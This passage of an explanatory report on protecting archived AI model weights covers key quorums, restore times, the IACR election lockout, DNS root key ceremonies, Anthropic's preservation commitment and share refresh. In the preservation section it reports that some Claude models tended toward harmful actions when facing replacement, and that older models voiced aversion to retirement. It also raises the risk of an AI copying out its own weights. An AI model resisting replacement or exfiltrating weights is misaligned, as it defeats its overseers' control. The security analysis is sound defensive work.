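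All these protections have to be in place before an attack, because a person cannot count on noticing the intruder and unplugging a drive in time. ITPro quotes Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, as saying that an AI-run attack goes from first warning to serious damage in seconds, not hours.

### How long a restore takes

Suppose an attacker has destroyed the working copies of a model with 2 TB of weights, but a locked backup survives. Restoring it under a 3-of-5 quorum takes five steps. All the times here are assumptions, apart from the transfer time, which follows from the speed of the link:

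1. Notify the custodians: 30 minutes.
2. Gather three of the five at the recovery machine: 6 hours.
3. Reconstruct the archive key and unlock the data key: 30 minutes.
4. Transfer and decrypt the weights: at 1 gigabit per second, 2 TB takes 16,000 seconds, or 4 hours 27 minutes. The machine decrypts the data as it arrives.
5. Verify the checksum and test the model: 30 minutes.

An automatic restore skips the first three steps because software already has the key. When a restore needs a quorum, the developer can save time by copying the encrypted file while the custodians travel. If the whole file arrives before they do, decrypting it at 2 gigabytes per second adds 17 minutes.

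| Link speed | Automatic restore | Quorum first, then transfer | Quorum and transfer together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 h 57 min | 51 h 57 min | 44 h 57 min |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 h 57 min | 11 h 57 min | 7 h 47 min |
| 10 gigabits per second | 57 min | 7 h 57 min | 7 h 47 min |

On the slowest link, the transfer causes nearly all the delay, and the quorum adds none if it meets while the transfer runs. On the fastest link, waiting for the custodians takes seven of the nearly eight hours. The transfer also takes seven hours at about 635 megabits per second, or at about 4.4 gigabits per second for a 14 TB checkpoint. If the backup has to travel by courier, as it might under the SL5 draft, the custodians will probably arrive before the drive.

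The six-hour estimate for gathering custodians is the least certain of these figures. If each custodian has an independent 80% chance of arriving in time, the chance of getting at least three of five is 94%. It drops to 74% for a 4-of-5 quorum and 33% for 5-of-5. Over a holiday, when each might have only a 50% chance, a 3-of-5 quorum would fail to assemble half the time. Threshold decryption could make travel unnecessary if the custodians can safely take part remotely. They also need one another's phone numbers on paper, because the attack may have disabled the company's email and directory.

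Cleaning up after the attack may take longer than gathering the custodians or transferring the weights. An attacker with ENCFORGE on the host controls the whole machine, so the developer has to rebuild it and close the attacker's way in before restoring anything. JADEPUFFER came back to the same server through the same flaw. Restoring automatically to a machine that is still exposed would give the attacker another copy to encrypt. If rebuilding takes a day, the custodians can gather during that time, and the quorum adds no delay.

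### A quick copy for emergencies

A developer whose customers cannot wait for the custodians can keep an extra copy of the current model under a faster approval process. For example, a software rule might let any two on-call engineers approve a restore within 30 minutes. Older copies still require the full quorum, since nobody is likely to need them urgently.

The backup machine writes two copies of each new version, encrypting each with a different data key. The engineers' system controls one data key, and the archive key encrypts the other. When the next version replaces this one, the developer keeps the quorum's copy and deletes the engineers' copy and its data key once any deletion lock expires. If both copies used the same data key, anyone who had saved that key while the model was current could decrypt the archived copy years later.

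The quick copy is easier to steal. Under the earlier assumptions, the served copy and a backup under a quorum together have a 5.2% yearly risk of theft. Adding a quick copy with a 1% risk brings the total to 6.1%, but lets the developer restore the model 6.5 hours sooner on a 10-gigabit link. If the developer needs such a restore once in ten years, that saves an average of 39 minutes of outage a year. With these numbers, the quick copy is worth having only if a theft of the weights would be less harmful to the developer than about 69 hours of outage. The developer of a leading secret model would probably consider a theft much worse than that.

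The quick copy makes more sense if it has the same protections as the served copy, because an intruder who could steal one could usually steal the other anyway. If it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft, it is worthwhile unless a theft would cost more than a 650-hour (27-day) outage. The copy should be kept at a second site in case of fire, with a deletion lock so that an intruder who reaches it cannot destroy it. A developer that serves the model from several data centres may already have enough spares, and can restore one site from another without opening a backup.

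Engineers must also remove any temporary access they create during an emergency, since such shortcuts tend to stay in place afterward. No customers are waiting for a retired model, so a two-day restore does little harm, and there is little reason to accept the extra risk of a copy that can be restored quickly. The greater risk for the model's owner is that custodians lose too many key shares.

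## Two quorums for rarely used keys: the IACR election of 2025 and the DNS root

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) threw out its election because one person had lost a key. Members had voted through Helios, an online system that encrypts the ballots. The three members of the election committee were trustees who each held part of the key material, and Helios needed all three to decrypt the result. Two completed their share of the decryption, but the third had irretrievably lost a private key, which IACR (2025) described to its members as "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

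The ballots were intact, but nobody could work around the loss, because two shares of a 3-of-3 key are as useless to its owners as to a thief. IACR called a new election for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. The trustee who had lost the key resigned, and a replacement took over. IACR also lowered the quorum to 2-of-3 and promised the trustees a written procedure to follow before and during the vote.

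The 3-of-3 rule was meant to stop any two trustees from secretly reading members' votes. heise online's *WTF* remarks that cryptographers apparently thought this a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Seventeen months earlier, IACR (2024) had posted the abstract of a paper on trustees in elections, which warned that the "use of trustees is more challenging than it might seem". The paper had found that one of the few published methods for election trustees to create a threshold key together was insecure. This matters for the new 2-of-3 quorum because its trustees have to exchange shares when they create the key, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. When every trustee must take part, each can make a key alone and the software can combine the public halves.

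### The price of a higher quorum

Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of losing a share before anyone needs it, and that the losses are independent. A 3-of-3 key fails if anyone loses a share:

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

A 2-of-3 key fails only if at least two people do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

If each person has a 5% chance of losing what they hold, independently of the others, a 3-of-5 key has a 0.12% chance of becoming unusable, because at least three shares must be lost. A 3-of-3 key becomes unusable if any share is lost, which has a 14% chance of happening, nearly three times the chance of losing a whole key kept by one person.

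The last column of the table gives the chance that a thief gets a quorum, assuming, as before, a 5% chance of getting each share.

| Quorum | Chance of a lockout | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.013% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |

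Raising the quorum while keeping the same number of custodians makes theft harder and lockout more likely. Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 makes theft nearly forty times rarer and a lockout about twenty times more common. IACR lowered its quorum, which on these numbers makes a lockout about twenty times rarer but makes it more than fifty times more likely that someone can read the votes.

This may not have been the right trade for an election. The lockout set IACR back a month and required a second vote, but no rerun could make exposed votes secret again. A developer with a model in service is in a similar position, because it can make a new backup if it is locked out of the old one. For a retired model with no other copy, a lockout is as permanent as a theft, and a 3-of-3 key would be reckless.

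Adding custodians can reduce both risks at once. The 3-of-5 row is better than the 2-of-3 row in both columns, but it requires two more people to choose, train and keep in touch with. IACR's trustees were the three members of its election committee, so a larger quorum would have required trustees from outside the committee.

Shamir's scheme sets how many shares are needed to recover a secret, but does not specify where custodians keep them, how anyone finds the custodians ten years later, or how the custodians know that a request is genuine. Kacsmar and colleagues analyse these matters as a "ceremony", the security researcher Carl Ellison's term for a protocol that includes the people and what they do. They found that small differences in how people use secret sharing can weaken its security, and that studying the cryptography alone would not reveal this.

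### The people around the DNS root key

IANA, part of the internet's coordinating body ICANN, publishes an unusual amount about its key ceremonies. It manages the key at the top of the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. The system's top level, the root zone, has carried digital signatures since 2010. These help resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, detect forged answers. IANA uses the root key to sign a second set of keys, which the company Verisign uses for everyday signing.

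Copies of the root key sit in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in El Segundo, California, and the other in Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access among several groups:

| Role | What each person holds | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | A guard key that every officer's box also needs | At least 2 |
| Safe controller | The combination of one safe | 4 per site |
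| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box inside a safe | 7 per site |
| Recovery share holder | One share of the key that encrypts the backups | 7 in total |
| Internal witness | No key, but confirms that everyone followed the procedure | At least 2 |

The officers and the share holders come from the internet's technical community. They are not allowed to belong to IANA, ICANN or Verisign, and no contract requires them to attend. One safe holds the devices and another holds the officers' boxes, and nobody is allowed to know both combinations. Signing with the root key takes at least nine people, including three officers.

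The officers' quorum is 3-of-7, but it does not split the root key. Each box contains a smart card, and three cards together activate the device. The hardware enforces this approval rule, and the whole key is always inside the device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, so the cards' security depends on the boxes, the safes and the people watching.

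The key that encrypts the backups is split into seven shares, with a quorum of five. IANA forbids any one person or organisation to hold the whole key. Each holder keeps a share in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar. This arrangement resembles a weight archive much more closely than the officers' cards do, because the custodians keep their shares off site and a thief would also need the encrypted backup.

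As the table of risks above shows, a 3-of-7 quorum is easy to assemble but also fairly easy to steal, which is tolerable for cards that never leave a guarded building. A 5-of-7 quorum is much harder to steal but more likely to fail. IANA can accept that risk because it can replace the root key. If the devices have failed and the share holders are unavailable, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to generate a temporary root key and publish it as the new one. Getting resolvers to trust the new key could be disruptive, but it can sign the same zone. An archive can't recover this way, because a new key cannot decrypt weights that were encrypted under the old one.

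### Scripts, witnesses and cameras

IANA's staff write a script of the steps before each ceremony. When the participants create a new key, somebody announces its fingerprint to the witnesses, who can compare it with later copies. If something unexpected happens, the administrator consults a witness before deciding what to do, and IANA treats the event as a security incident. At the end, the participants seal the devices and cards in signed, tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes.

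IANA broadcasts its ceremonies live and afterwards posts the recordings, audit footage and other records, as on its page for *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020). Outsiders can also attend as witnesses. A developer should record its own recoveries but not broadcast them, because a live stream would show a thief who the custodians are and when the weights are readable. An outside auditor could watch instead and compare the recording with the script without seeing the weights.

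A weight archive could copy IANA's check on signing requests almost unchanged. Each request comes as a file, and staff confirm its fingerprint with Verisign by another route, such as a phone call. At the ceremony, a Verisign representative known to the participants may read the fingerprint aloud over a loudspeaker. The participants can also have the software check the request against the previous one. In the Bybit theft, by contrast, the approvers relied on a web page that the attackers had altered. Before a restore, the engineer requesting it could phone the custodians and read out the fingerprints of the encrypted file and of the recovery machine's public key. Custodians who release their results only to that machine would then be harder to fool with a forged request.

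### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, maintenance staff found a fault that kept them out of one of the safes. The work that day included upgrading locks inside the safe, according to slides from IANA. Davies postponed the ceremony and considered moving it to the replica site in Virginia (*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). The Register (2020) reports that a locksmith drilled out the lock. On 15 February, Davies announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, three days late (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020).

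The delay was harmless because the ceremony was to produce signatures for April to June. It would have done much more harm to a company waiting to restore a destroyed model. The earlier estimate for a restore under a 3-of-5 quorum was under eight hours on a fast link, and a broken lock could add three days even if every custodian were present. A developer needs a second recovery machine at another site, and should open the safes periodically to find any faulty locks before it needs the contents.

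The next ceremony was due in April. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that its community representatives, the officers and share holders, are deliberately spread around the world to reduce risk. This protects against most events that could make many of them unavailable at once, such as a fire or action by a single country's police. But the pandemic stopped nearly all of them from travelling at the same time. Domain Incite (2020) reported that without a ceremony, resolvers would have been unable to validate signatures from July onward.

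IANA designed its sites so that staff could carry on after a disaster without the usual quorum, but according to its slides (IANA, 2020), nobody had properly defined when this was allowed. Staff had already drilled open the boxes of two representatives who had resigned. IANA now proposed to use three representatives' cards in their absence, either by having them send in their keys or by drilling open their boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied on a mailing list that this would shatter confidence in the model.

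IANA chose the gentler version. Four representatives sent in their box keys, and staff acted as their surrogates on 23 April, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). To avoid meeting again soon, the staff signed for three quarters at once instead of one, covering the root until the end of March 2021. IANA had added a scenario for such an extended signing period to its disaster procedure on 7 April. ICANN's *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign* (2020) confirms that ICANN held back the extra signatures and passed them on one quarter at a time.

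Myasoedov's objection had some merit, because staff with four officers' keys could open enough boxes for a quorum. But staff could always have drilled the boxes open. The officers' presence makes it hard for IANA to misuse the key unnoticed, and a public recording can partly serve the same purpose when they are absent. The signatures produced at a ceremony are also public, so outsiders can inspect them afterwards.

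A weight archive lacks that safeguard. If three custodians lend their shares to an employee for a day, the employee can open the weights and keep a copy, and no public output will reveal it. Custodians who cannot travel should instead take part remotely by threshold decryption. The developer should set that up in advance and decide who may declare an emergency. The developer also cannot do the equivalent of signing three quarters at once, because opening the archive early to prepare for a future restore would create the readable copy that the quorum is meant to prevent.

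### Proving that a share still exists

IANA signs with the root key every quarter, so it gets regular practice. Its policy also requires it to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. If a safe jams or an officer has lost a key, staff find out by the next ceremony at that site. The custodians of a retired model may go ten years without a real request, and a share could disappear in the first year without anyone noticing.

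The recovery shares have the same problem, since IANA needs them only to rebuild the system or set up new equipment. So it takes an inventory every year, in which each holder must prove they have their share. IANA also requires holders to record where their shares are, and recommends that each name an emergency contact. If a holder disappears, staff must try every known means of contact. If they recover the share but cannot show who had it in the meantime, they should treat it as compromised.

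This kind of check is worth copying because a 3-of-5 key gets weaker with each loss that goes unnoticed. After one loss, two more among the remaining four custodians would cause a lockout, and the chance of that rises from 0.12% to 1.4%. After two losses, all three remaining shares are needed, as with IACR's trustees, and the chance of a lockout is 14.3%. The developer should therefore issue a new set of shares after the first loss, while another loss would still leave enough shares to use the key. IACR could not have saved its election this way even if it had discovered the loss at once, because a 3-of-3 key has no spare share.

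IANA's policy calls for recovery procedures once two of the seven shares are permanently lost. It also covers the loss of more than four, which would be fatal if the backup key existed only as shares. But the devices at the two sites still hold the keys. As long as one of them works, IANA can create a new backup key, give out new shares and make new backups, though all seven holders must attend. A weight archive could do the same only if it kept a whole archive key, which would add the risk of theft described earlier.

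Possession of a sealed bag also doesn't guarantee that the card inside still works, and a holder's photograph proves only that the bag exists. IANA puts two cards in each bag, one from each of two sets. This gives some protection against a faulty card but none against a lost bag.

A developer can ask for better proof if each custodian has a private key, as in the SOPS arrangement. The developer encrypts a random number to the custodian's public key and asks for the number back. A correct answer shows that the key works and that somebody can use it, without exposing the key or opening any weights. The check takes a few minutes, so the developer could repeat it every three months. A custodian with a share on paper can only compare it with a checksum, and the developer has to trust the custodian to report the result accurately.

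These checks do not test whether the custodians can assemble, so the developer still needs the drills with a dummy file. Two drills a year with three custodians each are enough for all five to take part at least once. The developer can time each drill and replace the six-hour guess for gathering a quorum with a measurement. It should hold at least one drill without warning, since a drill scheduled a month ahead gives little evidence of who would answer on a holiday.

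### The new root key of 2026

On 11 October 2026 IANA began signing with a new root key, the second such change since 2010. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was still assessing reported effects on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The original plan was to change the key every three years. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains why eight years passed between the first change, in 2018, and the second. The pandemic disrupted ceremonies, with remote attendance in 2021 and a return to normal in 2022. In 2023 IANA generated a new key but had to retire it because the manufacturer no longer supported the devices that protected it. IANA then switched to another supplier and generated the key now in use.

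Most of the remaining time went into distributing the new key across the internet. IANA first published it in January 2025, 21 months before relying on it, so that resolvers could add it to their trusted keys. In a weight archive, only the backup machines need the new public key, and a quorum could re-encrypt the data keys of fifty models in an afternoon.

Destroying the old key afterwards is the dangerous step for an archive. IANA forbids archiving the root key and requires staff to destroy an old one at each site's next ceremony after it has been out of use for at least 30 days. Nobody needs the old root key by then, because the new key makes new signatures. But custodians of an archive key must keep it until no data key depends on it. If they destroy their old shares and later find a model they forgot to re-encrypt, they have lost that model. Before destroying the shares, they should list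 every stored copy, including those on tapes and drives that no machine can currently reach, and confirm that the new key unlocks each copy's data key.

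## Keeping retired models for decades: Anthropic's preservation commitment

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public or puts to significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons. First, in tests, some Claude models tended towards harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make this less likely. Second, some users value particular models. Third, researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones. Fourth, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though Anthropic calls this reason the most speculative.

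In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Anthropic called the promise "a small and low-cost first step". Storage is cheap, since 2 TB of weights fit on one ordinary drive. A key is harder to look after for thirty years than a drive, but the commitment does not mention encryption, keys or who can open the stored copies.

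Anthropic restated the promise in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The new version allows deletion in extreme cases, for instance if the law requires it. Anthropic also said it would try to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. The promise now covers models that Anthropic has "deployed", which would include one offered only to selected customers.

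Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Retirement normally ends public access to a model while the company keeps its weights, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains. But paying subscribers can still use Opus 3 and developers can request access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, though the company does not promise this for other models. Because a copy of Opus 3 is still being served, splitting the key to its archived copy would do little to reduce the total risk of theft.

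Other models are closer to true archive cases. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models, including Opus 3, that the company retired between January and November 2026. At that rate, an archive would gain about eighty models in ten years. The dates apply only to platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google set their own dates, so a copy may stay in use on their services after Anthropic retires the model.

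The reasons for keeping a model also affect how often somebody will open it. A model kept for its own sake could stay sealed for decades, but researchers might want to open it several times a year. A developer can give researchers a separate copy with its own keys and leave the last copy sealed. Anthropic also hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, which would require new copies to serve users. Some critics object to retirement itself. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay written for the research group Anima Labs, reports that many older Claude models express strong aversion to being retired and that newer ones express less.

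### What other developers do with old models

OpenAI gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It does not say in its retirement policy whether it keeps the weights afterwards. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model, which would require OpenAI to keep that model's weights. LatestLY reported that when OpenAI discontinued GPT-4 in ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" and give them to historians one day. The post is not a formal policy, and Altman did not say who could decrypt the drive.

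OpenAI also had to bring back a model, GPT-4o, which it had withdrawn when it released GPT-5. It restored the model because some paying users wanted more time, according to OpenAI (2026). The same announcement set GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, though other companies' software could still use it after that date. A developer might therefore keep the quick emergency copy for a few months after retirement, while a reversal is still likely, and rely on the quorum's copy only after that.

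Elon Musk's company xAI publishes old models instead. It released Grok-1 in March 2024 and later Grok 2.5, according to Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself*. In February 2026 Musk confirmed that Grok 3 would follow, as TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports. Publication can't be undone, but it removes the custody problem because anyone can keep a copy and there is no key to lose.

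### Losing shares over thirty years

If each custodian has a 5% chance per year of permanently losing their share, the losses are independent, and nobody replaces a lost share, then a 3-of-5 key has a 32% chance of being unrecoverable after ten years. The calculation is the same as for shares that leak slowly.

| Years | Chance that a given share is gone | 3-of-5 lockout, no replacement | 3-of-5 lockout, yearly replacement |
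|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 40% | 32% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 75% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 79% | 93% | 3.4% |

The last column assumes that the custodians check every year and replace whatever is missing while at least three shares survive.

Adding custodians does not make up for neglect. With a 3-of-7 key and no replacement, the ten-year chance of a lockout falls from 32% to 10%. But if each share also has a 5% yearly chance of leaking, the chance that a thief collects three shares rises from 32% to 58%.

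Garg and colleagues consider continual assurance critical in their backup scheme because an owner may need a key only once a year. The scheme also includes share refresh. Their 67-of-100 quorum shows why both matter. If each of the 100 custodians had a 5% yearly chance of losing their share and nobody replaced lost shares, only about 60 would be left on average after ten years. The owner would then have about a 91% chance of being locked out, although a thief would have almost no chance of collecting 67 shares.

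### Refreshing the shares

In the refresh described earlier, a dealer who knew the secret drew a new polynomial. The custodians can do it without a dealer by adding random numbers to their shares in a way that leaves the secret unchanged. For a 3-of-5 key:

1. Each custodian writes a random polynomial with a constant term of zero, such as 3x + 4x².
2. Each custodian calculates its value at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, keeps the value for their own number and sends the others to the matching custodians.
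3. Each custodian adds up the five values they now have and adds the total to their old share.
4. The custodians test the new shares and then destroy the old ones.

As before, the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Suppose the custodians' five polynomials add up to 8x + 14x².

| Custodian | Old share | Total added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
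| 4 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

The secret is the value of the curve at x = 0, where the added polynomial is zero, so the secret stays the same. Custodians 1, 3 and 5 can check this with the same multipliers as before. They get 4 × 3 + 3 × 7 + 11 × 10 = 143, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17.

A thief who stole shares 1 and 3 before the refresh and share 5 after it has three shares, but they don't form a quorum. To recover the old share 5, the thief would have to subtract the total that custodian 5 added. That total is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 16, and each possibility leads to a different secret, so the thief learns nothing about the key from the third theft.

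In the earlier example, refreshing the shares every year kept the chance of theft over ten years to 1.2%. Refreshing every two years raises it to 3.9%, and every five years to 15%. A developer whose custodians keep paper shares in distant safes might reasonably choose to refresh every two years.

A refresh can also destroy an archive. If one custodian uses a constant term of 1 instead of 0, the shared secret changes from 7 to 8, and nobody can open the archive once the old shares are gone. Before destroying the old shares, the custodians should encrypt a dummy value with the archive's public key and decrypt it twice, once with new shares 1, 2 and 3 and once with new shares 3, 4 and 5. These tests would reveal a changed secret or a single bad share.

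Refreshing the shares works less well if the developer stores encrypted shares beside the weights, as SOPS does. A thief who copies the files gets a complete set of encrypted shares and can spend years collecting the custodians' private keys. Splitting the secret again does not change the set the thief already has, so the custodians also have to replace their private keys regularly and destroy the old ones.

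### Passing the shares to new custodians

Over thirty years most of the custodians will leave. A quorum of the old group can give shares to a new group without reconstructing the key, and the new group can have a different quorum. Suppose custodians 1, 3 and 5, with refreshed shares 3, 7 and 10, hand over to three people called A, B and C under a 2-of-3 quorum, which keeps the arithmetic short:

1. Each old custodian splits their own share as if it were a secret, using a straight line because the new quorum is two. Custodian 1 might use 3 + 2x, custodian 3 might use 7 + 5x and custodian 5 might use 10 + 4x.
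2. They send the values at x = 1 to A, at x = 2 to B and at x = 3 to C. A receives 5, 12 and 14, B receives 7, 0 and 1, and C receives 9, 5 and 5.
3. Each new custodian multiplies the three numbers by the old group's multipliers, 4, 3 and 11, and adds them. A gets 4 × 5 + 3 × 12 + 11 × 14 = 210, which leaves 6. B gets 5 and C gets 4.

A and B can now recover the secret, because the line through their two points has the value 2 × 6 − 5 = 7 at x = 0.

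The archive key has not changed, so custodians 1, 3 and 5 can still open the archive if they keep their old shares. The developer should transfer or refresh the shares as soon as one person leaves. That person then has one outdated share, which is useless unless two others kept theirs from the same set. If three custodians leave together on bad terms, the developer needs a new archive key and new data keys, and has to find and destroy the old encrypted copies.

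### Encryption that has to last

Refreshing key shares does nothing against a thief who keeps a stolen file until someone can break its encryption, and the developer cannot strengthen the encryption on that copy.

Shamir's splitting does not rely on computational difficulty, and the best general quantum attack on a 256-bit symmetric key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far out of reach. The public-key layer is weaker, because a large enough quantum computer could calculate an ElGamal or RSA private key from the public key. A thief would then need no custodians, so the archive needs the combination of a conventional key and ML-KEM described earlier. The messages that custodians send one another during a refresh or transfer need the same protection, since a thief could record them now and decrypt them later.

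For a retired model, the developer can also skip the public-key layer. The model enters the archive only once, so the custodians can meet that day and use a symmetric archive key. To recover the model later, they would have to either reconstruct the key or use a threshold version of a symmetric cipher, which NIST has not yet standardized.

AI systems now help find weaknesses in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a version of the symmetric cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither would decrypt a weight archive, because HAWK does not encrypt files and the full AES remains unbroken. But HAWK had survived two years of expert review, so the attack on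 it is a reason not to rely on any young quantum-resistant system alone, including ML-KEM.

If a cipher starts to look weak, the developer can encrypt the existing encrypted files again without decrypting them first. This needs no quorum and creates no readable copy, but it gives the custodians a second key to look after.

### When an old model is no longer worth stealing

Guarding a retired model may seem pointless if anyone can download one that is just as good, and this objection has become stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (November 2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as companies whose frontier models had publicly available weights. By late 2026 the best downloadable models were some months behind the leading private ones. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year to the day after the date in its name, so a downloadable model may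 already match a typical private one by the time its developer retires it. The EU's code exempts private models in this position from its security duties.

However, the gap is an average over many skills, and an old model could still be better at one dangerous task. The objection also does not apply to models a developer never released widely. One is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic deprecated it in June 2026 but had not set a retirement date by December. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. If Anthropic uses a model it is holding back significantly within the company, the preservation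 promise covers that model too, and its weights may be far more valuable than those of any downloadable model.

Versions without safeguards are a less clear case. A developer may keep a copy from before safety training, which would answer requests that the public version refuses. This matters mainly if the archived model is more capable than downloadable models, because people can train the refusals out of those.

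Anthropic's promise to preserve a model still applies after the model stops being dangerous. Theft then matters less, but losing the model matters as much as before, so the quorum should be lower. Suppose each share has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen each year. If the developer uses the transfer procedure to lower the quorum from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5, the yearly chance of a lockout falls from 0.12% to 0.003%, and the chance that a thief gets the key rises to 2.3%. The added theft risk is acceptable for a model no better than one anyone can download for free. The developer could review each model once a year and lower its quorum only when downloadable models match it on every dangerous task the developer tests.

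Publishing the weights would protect them from loss even better, but Anthropic says it wants to consider how open-weight models could affect AI welfare. If a model's interests might matter, letting anyone use a copy as they like could be worse for the model than keeping it in storage.

### Deleting a model by destroying shares

Keeping every model could be a mistake. In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic discovers, months after releasing a model, that it is extremely dangerous, for example because it is good at building biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Haggstrom thinks this plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the commitment. Anthropic's exception for extreme cases, stated two months later, gives only legally required deletion as an example,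 but its wording could also cover this case.

A commenter on Haggstrom's essay proposed keeping such a model in an offline, high-security facility for safety research, perhaps with a date for permanent deletion. A split key suits this plan because the archived model is not running and so cannot copy itself, and other AI systems on the company's network cannot collect offline shares. Shares do not expire, so the custodians would have to destroy them on the deletion date.

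With a t-of-n key, deletion takes n − t + 1 custodians, because that leaves one share fewer than the quorum.

| Quorum | Custodians needed to open | Custodians needed to delete |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 |

A 3-of-7 scheme suits the models the company most wants to preserve because it makes accidental or malicious deletion difficult. If the company may need to destroy a model quickly, 5-of-7 is better, since three custodians can delete it even if the other four refuse.

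Nobody can prove that a custodian destroyed every copy of a share. If each of five custodians has an independent 5% chance of leaving a usable copy behind, a 3-of-5 key has a 0.12% chance of remaining recoverable. Each refresh also leaves an old set of shares that must be destroyed. With thirty sets, there is a 3.4% chance that at least one still contains a quorum. Deletion is therefore most reliable if the custodians have recorded the destruction of each old set.

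### If the company ends

Anthropic has promised only to try to preserve its model weights if the company ceases to exist. Five employees would be poor key custodians then, because they could all lose their jobs in the same week. The storage account might close if nobody pays the bill, and a court-appointed administrator might sell the weights with the company's other assets. Anthropic would also have to decide in advance whether a merger counts as the end of the company.

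For the archive to outlast the company, people outside the company must hold a full quorum of shares. With a 3-of-5 key, that means at least three outside custodians, who might work for a university, a national archive and a law firm in different countries. Those three could also decrypt the model while the company is still operating, if they had the encrypted file. To prevent this, the company could leave the file with a fourth organisation that holds no shares and may release it only after the company closes. The company would need to pay for the storage in advance.

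The new owners of the archive would also need more than the weights, so the stored files should include the model's architecture, the software that runs it, the program that divides text into tokens, and instructions for someone who never worked at the company. If the custodians are supposed to delete dangerous models instead of passing them on, the developer has to identify those models before it closes, because afterwards there may be nobody with the authority to decide.

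## How quorums weaken in use: HashiCorp Vault and the Ronin bridge

A quorum that requires three people when it is created may require only one a few years later, even though nobody decided to weaken it. Companies that use HashiCorp Vault often replace its split key with an automatic one because entering the key shares after every restart is a nuisance. At the Ronin bridge, a temporary permission that nobody withdrew helped thieves take about $622 million.

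### Vault and automatic unsealing

Companies use Vault to store the passwords, certificates and encryption keys that their other software needs. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* describes three layers of keys. An encryption key encrypts the stored data, a root key encrypts the encryption key, and an unseal key encrypts the root key. By default, Vault splits the unseal key with Shamir's scheme. HashiCorp's *operator init*, the manual page for setting up a new server, lists defaults of five shares and a quorum of three.

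A Vault server always starts "sealed", able to reach its data but not decrypt it. Three custodians must each enter a share to unseal it. The server then keeps the root key in memory until someone seals or restarts it, or its storage fails. So the quorum protects a server that is switched off, or a stolen copy of its disk, but a running Vault is as exposed as a served copy of a model. One administrator can seal it again. A weight archive could copy this rule by letting any single custodian halt a recovery.

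Servers restart often, and custodians must unseal each one separately. A company that restarts five Vault servers once a month needs 60 unsealings a year, with three people each time. HashiCorp calls this "a very manual process" and says most users will be better off with automatic unsealing. The starting server then sends its encrypted root key to a cloud key service or a hardware security module, which decrypts it without the custodians.

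The cloud key is a single point of control, because an intruder who can use it and has a copy of Vault's storage needs no custodian. HashiCorp's *Sealing best practices* points out that the company must also trust the cloud provider. It recommends letting only Vault use the key, logging every use, and checking that nothing else tries to use it.

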